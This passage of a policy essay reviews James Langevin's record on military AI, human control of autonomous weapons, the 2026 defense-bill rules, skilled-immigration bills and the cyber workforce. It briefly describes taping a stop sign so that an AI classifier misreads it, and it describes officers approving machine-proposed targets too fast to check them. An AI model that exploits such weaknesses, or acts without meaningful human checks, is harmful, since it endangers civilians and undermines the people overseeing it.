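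Other purchases were still slow. The Pentagon had canceled a large contract for cloud computing, which AI needs for storage and processing power, and had delayed the award of its replacement from April to December 2022. Langevin also worried that the new office and the chief information officer would hinder each other. Palmieri's staff had found about 21 working groups that oversaw some part of the new office's work.

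In 2023 Langevin said he still met companies almost daily that had useful technology but no clear way to offer it to the government. By then he worked in the private sector, so he may have had a personal interest in easier contracts. But his complaint matches what Schmidt and Deasy told Congress earlier.

### When the machine is faster than its supervisor

The Pentagon can buy an AI system quickly and still require a person's approval before it acts, so faster purchasing does not by itself threaten ethical limits. A conflict arises when the military wants the system because it acts faster than people can.

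Suppose a targeting system searches drone video and proposes 120 targets an hour. An officer needs five minutes to check each one against other intelligence and look for civilians nearby, so one officer can check 12 an hour. The commander could assign ten officers, ignore most of the proposals, or have one officer approve all 120 at 30 seconds each. The last option would preserve the system's full speed, and a person would still approve every strike, but the officer would mostly be trusting the machine.

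Military planners distinguish between a person "in the loop", who must approve each action, and a person "on the loop", who watches the system and can stop it. At the 2021 hearing, Louie called keeping people in the loop a "losing strategy" against cyber attacks that move at machine speed. He was talking about computer networks, where a mistaken decision to block traffic is usually reversible, unlike a mistaken strike on a house. Earlier in the hearing, he had said that commanders must be accountable for the autonomous weapons they deploy.

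Work thought speed and ethics could support each other. He argued that AI could reduce civilian casualties by making targeting more precise, and that commanders would adopt it sooner once they trusted it. This is a strong argument for careful testing. Porter had warned in 2018 that systems trained on internet images generally did worse on drone footage. She also described researchers who put tape on a stop sign and caused an AI system to classify it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. An army that skipped testing would field systems sooner, but with faults like these. Testing would not remove the delay in the targeting example, however, because the officer would still need five minutes to make an independent check.

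Palmieri listed the Pentagon's five principles for AI: its use should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means that people can switch off a system that does not work as intended. In May 2022 Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, said he supported the principles but expected China and Russia to ignore them. He said those countries would have a "massive advantage" in a battle between AI systems.

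Moulton probably overstated the disadvantage. Any commander wants a weapon that works reliably and turns off when told to, whatever the enemy does. His objection is stronger where following ethical limits takes time, because a rival willing to kill more civilians by mistake could skip the five-minute check. He wanted to keep the limits and proposed an international agreement modeled on the Geneva ban on chemical weapons adopted after the First World War.

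Langevin did not take up the point at that hearing. He asked instead about the new office, cloud computing, contractors' cyber security and the military's use of radio frequencies. His belief that ethics sets the United States apart is a reason to accept limits, but he never said how much military disadvantage the country should accept to keep them.

### What he said about autonomous weapons

Langevin has said little on record about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. In the four hearings and his 2023 statement, he did not say whether the United States should build them, whether a person should have to approve each attack, or whether Congress should set the rules. His opening questions in 2020 and 2021 dealt with purchasing, research and talent, though two later exchanges came closer to the subject.

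In September 2020 Langevin asked how to press countries that developed AI without American safeguards. Schmidt said he knew of no technical way to stop China from misusing AI for surveillance. Work said 100 officials from 13 democracies had met that week to discuss the ethical use of military AI. Langevin asked whether the United Nations or anyone else was working seriously on an international framework. Work said the main effort was a UN group of government experts on autonomous weapons, which met under a treaty restricting certain conventional weapons.

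In March 2021, Ro Khanna of California asked how people would keep control of defense decisions. Work cited Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force. He concluded that a human would always make decisions over human life, a generous reading because the directive does not require a person to approve every attack. Langevin replied that other countries might "do things very differently" and that "We can't let that happen". He called for American leadership and international engagement on AI.

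His reply suggests that he accepted Work's account of American policy and thought the main danger came from abroad. But it was a passing comment rather than a considered position on the weapons.

### From Pentagon policy to law

Langevin used legislation to speed up the adoption of AI and require a strategy for it. In these hearings he did not propose a law on human control of weapons, which left that question to Pentagon policy. The Pentagon can update a directive as technology changes without waiting for Congress, but a new administration can weaken it just as easily. Langevin had seen this danger in cyber security, when John Bolton abolished the White House coordinator's post.

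The danger became more concrete in 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy that would require AI suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. On June 5, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09.

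Anthropic's refusal fits Langevin's observation that some developers want limits on their own technology. But a supplier's terms are a weak safeguard if the Pentagon can punish the supplier or buy from someone else.

The Senate Armed Services Committee responded in its version of the NDAA for fiscal year 2027, which it finished on June 10. The text largely follows a bill by Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Chris Coons of Delaware. It also draws on work by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) covers his provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

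The bill would put the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. It would also require that people be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that the system record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon's testing office would check whether a system worked under realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, and the department would keep a record of failures and near misses. The bill would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems and AI, so it seeks both faster adoption and ethical limits, as Langevin did.

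These rules would do more than a strategy can, but they would not resolve the problem in the targeting example. An officer who approved each target in 30 seconds could still supervise the system and stop it, and the bill's phrase sets no minimum time for human judgment. The target records would at least help investigators reconstruct a mistaken strike. The testing rules address the faults Porter described, but they depend on an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

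The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version in early June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). It would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but it gives the department more freedom to decide the details, which is closer to Langevin's approach.

Don Beyer of Virginia, Tom Barrett of Michigan and Sara Jacobs of California introduced a separate bill, H.R. 9729, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, in July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the bill would require either "meaningful human oversight" or a human decision-maker in the loop for an intentionally lethal strike. Beyer said a person would always remain in the loop, but the "or" in the summary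 could allow a person to watch the system without approving each attack.

The annual defense bill is the quicker way to pass a statute. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges Congress to include strong limits in the bill, which POGO, a government watchdog group, describes as "almost done". If the final text follows the House version, human control of American autonomous weapons will still depend mainly on a directive that the administration is rewriting.

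## Finding and training people for cyber and AI work

At the AI hearings of September 2020 and March 2021, Langevin said that great power competition "is also a race for talent". He wanted to train more Americans, keep skilled foreigners in the country, and make government better at hiring and keeping experts. Training produces more American experts, but takes several years. Keeping a foreign researcher gives the country another expert immediately and may deny one to a rival. Better hiring mostly moves people from American companies to government agencies, which helps the Pentagon and CISA but doesn't increase the country's total number of experts.

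### A digital academy and a civilian reserve

The NSCAI proposed a United States Digital Service Academy, a new university partly modeled on the military academies. Commissioners told the House Armed Services Committee in 2020 that students would pay no tuition, spend their summers as interns in government and industry, and then owe five years as civil servants. Schmidt called the proposal perhaps the commission's strongest recommendation.

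Mignon Clyburn, a member of the commission who had previously served on the Federal Communications Commission, told the House Armed Services Committee in March 2021 that the academy's first class could take seven years to graduate. If approved that year, the academy might not have produced graduates until about 2028, three years after the commission's deadline for an "AI-ready" Pentagon. Robert Work put the initial investment at $40 million. Clyburn recalled a figure of $50,000 per student, which seems low for a free technical degree at a new university.

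Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, asked whether graduates would leave for private companies as soon as their five years were up. Schmidt replied that the people he had met at the Pentagon left for more interesting work, not for money. If he was right, the government would have lost the academy's graduates too unless agencies gave them more interesting work.

Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat who had paid for her degree through military service, asked whether more scholarships of that kind would be cheaper than a new university. Schmidt said military programs do not supply civilian agencies. This did not fully answer her question, because civilian versions already existed. One, CyberCorps, pays for a student's education in return for government work, and the commission wanted to expand it. Scholarships can grow much faster than a new university because the classrooms and teachers are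 already there.

The commission also proposed a National Reserve Digital Corps for people who would not leave their careers to join the government. Members would serve 38 days a year, which Work described as two days a month plus two weeks. A full-time employee works roughly 230 days a year, so it would take about six reservists to work as many days. Reservists could teach a course or find flaws in a project plan, but they could not run a system that needs daily attention. Houlahan also asked about conflicts of interest. For instance, an engineer from a cloud computing company might advise an agency that was about to buy cloud services. Clyburn said there should be vetting but gave no rules for it.

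Houlahan added that she was an engineer and had spent years in the military reserves without being called on. Schmidt said the government had not known how to find her, and Langevin said he "completely" agreed. A digital corps could have had the same problem unless agencies knew what skills its members had and asked for them.

Langevin otherwise left most of the discussion of the academy to colleagues, including Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who was preparing a bill to create it. In his 2021 opening statement, he put more emphasis on retraining, through a system to "dynamically upskill our workforce as the technology evolves". Retraining suits AI better than a single degree does, since much of what a graduate had learned could be out of date before the five years of service ended.

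When Langevin left office in January 2023, Congress had not created the academy or the reserve corps. The Pentagon now uses the name Cyber Service Academy for a scholarship program at existing colleges, which is closer to Houlahan's cheaper alternative.

The Solarium Commission released its own plan for the federal cyber workforce, a white paper, in early September 2020. José-Marie Griffiths, an NSCAI commissioner and university president in South Dakota, hosted the release event. At the hearing two weeks later, Langevin told her that colleges were vital to both cyber and AI. But Griffiths warned against treating workers in the two fields as one group. Both need computer science, but after that their training and missions differ. Someone who can defend a network may not know how to test whether an AI system is reliable. She also said the government had no way of knowing which of its employees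 already had AI skills, or even who in the military could write code.

### The National Security Innovation Pathway Act

Langevin's main proposal on immigration was a bill he and Stefanik introduced in June 2020. He said in Vote Smart's *Langevin, Stefanik Introduce Legislation to Retain Top Talent for National Security* (2020) that American universities and companies attract "some of the best minds" and develop their expertise. The Pentagon could pay for a foreign scientist's research but had no way to help that scientist stay.

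Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Security Innovation Pathway Act* (2020), a scientist or technical expert could qualify in any of three ways:

- by working for an American employer on technology that supports national security;
- by doing research at an American university with Pentagon funding;
- by having expertise in a technology that the national defense strategies identified as critical.

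The defense secretary would choose from these candidates by competition and confirm in writing that admitting each one was essential to critical research or otherwise served national security. The Department of Homeland Security would then process the application for permanent residence (a green card), and the ordinary rules on who may enter the country would still apply. Successful applicants could bring their spouses and children. They would not count against the usual annual limits on green cards.

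The bill also set a fee of $2,000 per application, with a quarter going to scholarships for students entering defense research. This link between foreign recruitment and American training was mostly symbolic, since even 500 applications a year would have raised only $250,000 for scholarships.

The original bill allowed 100 people in the first year and 500 a year from 2025. The version in that summer's House defense bill cut this to 10 in the first year, rising slowly to 100. Langevin told the September 2020 hearing that he would start with 10 and would like to expand rapidly.

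Ten people a year could not relieve a national shortage, but Langevin argued in a July 2022 floor speech, transcribed by Vote Smart, that "a small group of driven visionaries can upend the status quo". This is true of some scientists, but officials would have to recognize them early, because researchers who are already famous can often use the existing visas for people of extraordinary ability. The program would have helped most with younger scientists whose importance was not yet obvious, and they are the hardest to pick.

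He also cited a 1949 law that lets the director of the CIA obtain permanent residence for people valuable to national security. This precedent counters the objection that a security agency should have no say in immigration, but it is not evidence that the Pentagon would choose people well.

### The espionage objection and the votes

The most serious objection was that foreign researchers might steal American technology. The same week Langevin and Stefanik introduced their bill, MeriTalk reported on a Senate proposal aimed at researchers who come to the United States for that purpose. The proposal would have required universities to tell the State Department which sensitive technologies a foreign researcher could access.

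Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, raised the general problem at the March 2021 hearing without mentioning Langevin's bill. He said the FBI had investigated more than a thousand cases of Chinese theft of American technology. Schmidt answered that the government should prosecute theft to the full extent of the law and could investigate Chinese students. But he said many of the top AI researchers were graduate students from China working at American universities, and the United States needed to keep them. Louie wanted universities to get more help with security, since few can defend themselves against a foreign government.

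In the 2022 debate, Langevin replied that every applicant would go through thorough background checks. With only ten people a year, the government could check each one carefully. Such checks can uncover past ties to a foreign military, but a scientist's relatives abroad could still be pressured later.

The objection is weaker for people who already work in a Pentagon-funded laboratory than for scientists recruited from overseas. Those already in the laboratory have seen the research, and forcing them to leave would send that knowledge abroad. Admitting a scientist from overseas would give that person access for the first time.

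The House passed the measure three times. It approved the 2021 version by 225 to 187, according to Bill Sponsor's *House Amendment 121 to House Bill 4350* (2021). In early 2022, Langevin added the text to a large bill on competition with China, through the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 117-31* (2022). The House passed the measure again that July, by 226 to 201, according to the Congressional Record (2022). None of these versions became law, because the provision was dropped in negotiations with the Senate.

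Only 11 Republicans voted for it in July 2022. Stefanik, the Republican who had introduced the original bill with Langevin, voted no. In 2020 she had said that bill would help people "bring further innovation to our national security strategy", according to Ripon Advance's *Stefanik proposes bipartisan national security workforce bill*. McCaul and Gallagher, Langevin's partners on the cyber caucus and the Solarium Commission, also voted no. The roll call doesn't record members' reasons, but the program's size was probably not the main obstacle, since Stefanik voted no even after it was cut from hundreds of people to ten.

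### Getting experts into government and keeping them

Changing how the government hires was less divisive. Griffiths listed several workforce provisions that Congress was considering for the defense bill in 2020. One would test having applicants for technical jobs submit samples of their work. Another would create unclassified workspaces, where people could work without a security clearance. A third would expand the military's aptitude test to cover computational thinking, the ability to break a problem into steps a computer can carry out. That would help find recruits who had a talent for programming but had never studied it.

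Langevin's 2021 package of amendments included a Chief Digital Recruiting Officer for the Pentagon to focus on attracting and retaining digital talent, according to the press release on Vote Smart. Schmidt had told the 2020 hearing that a job offer could take three months, and that such delays put off people willing to serve for low pay. This officer could notice when a good candidate had been waiting too long.

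To keep the technical experts it recruits, the government would also have to change its rules on postings and promotion. Schmidt recalled a brilliant young man who analyzed cyber attacks for the government and was due to move to a nontechnical job the following week in a routine rotation. Clyburn said the lack of technical careers in the military was arguably the biggest obstacle to modernization. Many of the experts the commission had interviewed at the start of its work had since left government because they could not keep working on AI.

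In his 2023 statement to the House Intelligence Committee, Langevin advised the intelligence agencies to make career progression more flexible, encourage innovation and create better ways for university students to join. He did not say which rules they should change. A more flexible system might promote a skilled analyst without making her a manager, or let her spend three years at a company and return at a higher grade.

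### How many cyber jobs are empty?

In the same statement, Langevin said that "over 700,000" cyber security jobs were unfilled. He gave no source, but the figure is close to the national totals published in 2022 by CyberSeek, a job-market site supported by the federal standards agency. CyberSeek counts online job advertisements over twelve months, so its totals include jobs that have since been filled. They also include jobs in which security is only one of several duties, and most of the employers are private.

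By mid-2025 CyberSeek's total had fallen to about 514,000. The drop does not measure how much of the work AI had taken over, because companies also advertise fewer jobs when money is tight. AI can also raise or lower demand for workers. An analyst with good AI tools can check many more alerts in a day, but attackers have the same tools and can produce more attacks. Langevin was right that employers wanted a great many people, but the number he used does not measure how many the government lacked or which skills were scarce.

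### The institute at Rhode Island College

After leaving Congress, Langevin launched the Institute for Cybersecurity and Emerging Technologies in Rhode Island College's business school on November 6, 2023. He said it would train "the next generation of leaders and innovators in cybersecurity" and work with companies, other colleges and schools in the region, according to the college's *With Launch of New Institute, RIC is Poised to Become Leader*. Jen Easterly, then director of CISA, came to the launch and urged students to work at her agency, even for a short time.

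Rhode Island College's *Institute for Cybersecurity & Emerging Technologies* has a cyber range, a closed network where students and company teams practice against real attack methods without endangering working systems. This gives beginners some of the experience that employers ask for and lectures cannot provide. The institute also lists degree programs in AI, cyber defense and data analytics, and a national designation as a Center of Academic Excellence in Cyber Defense.

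Langevin's work in the state has since widened to include AI. Governor Dan McKee made him chair of a Rhode Island AI task force in 2024. The institute now houses an AI Hub that offers the public free resources and connects workers to training in using AI responsibly. The hub plans to hold a summit in early 2027.

The college cites CyberSeek's count of more than 2,700 openings in Rhode Island and a federal projection that jobs for information security analysts will grow by 34.7 percent between 2021 and 2031 to show that graduates will find work. The projection starts before generative AI came into wide use, so it is a poor guide for a student choosing a degree in 2026. The number of students who have finished the institute's programs and found jobs in the field would be better evidence. The college's page promotes the institute's focus on job placement but gives no figures for enrollment or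 graduates hired.
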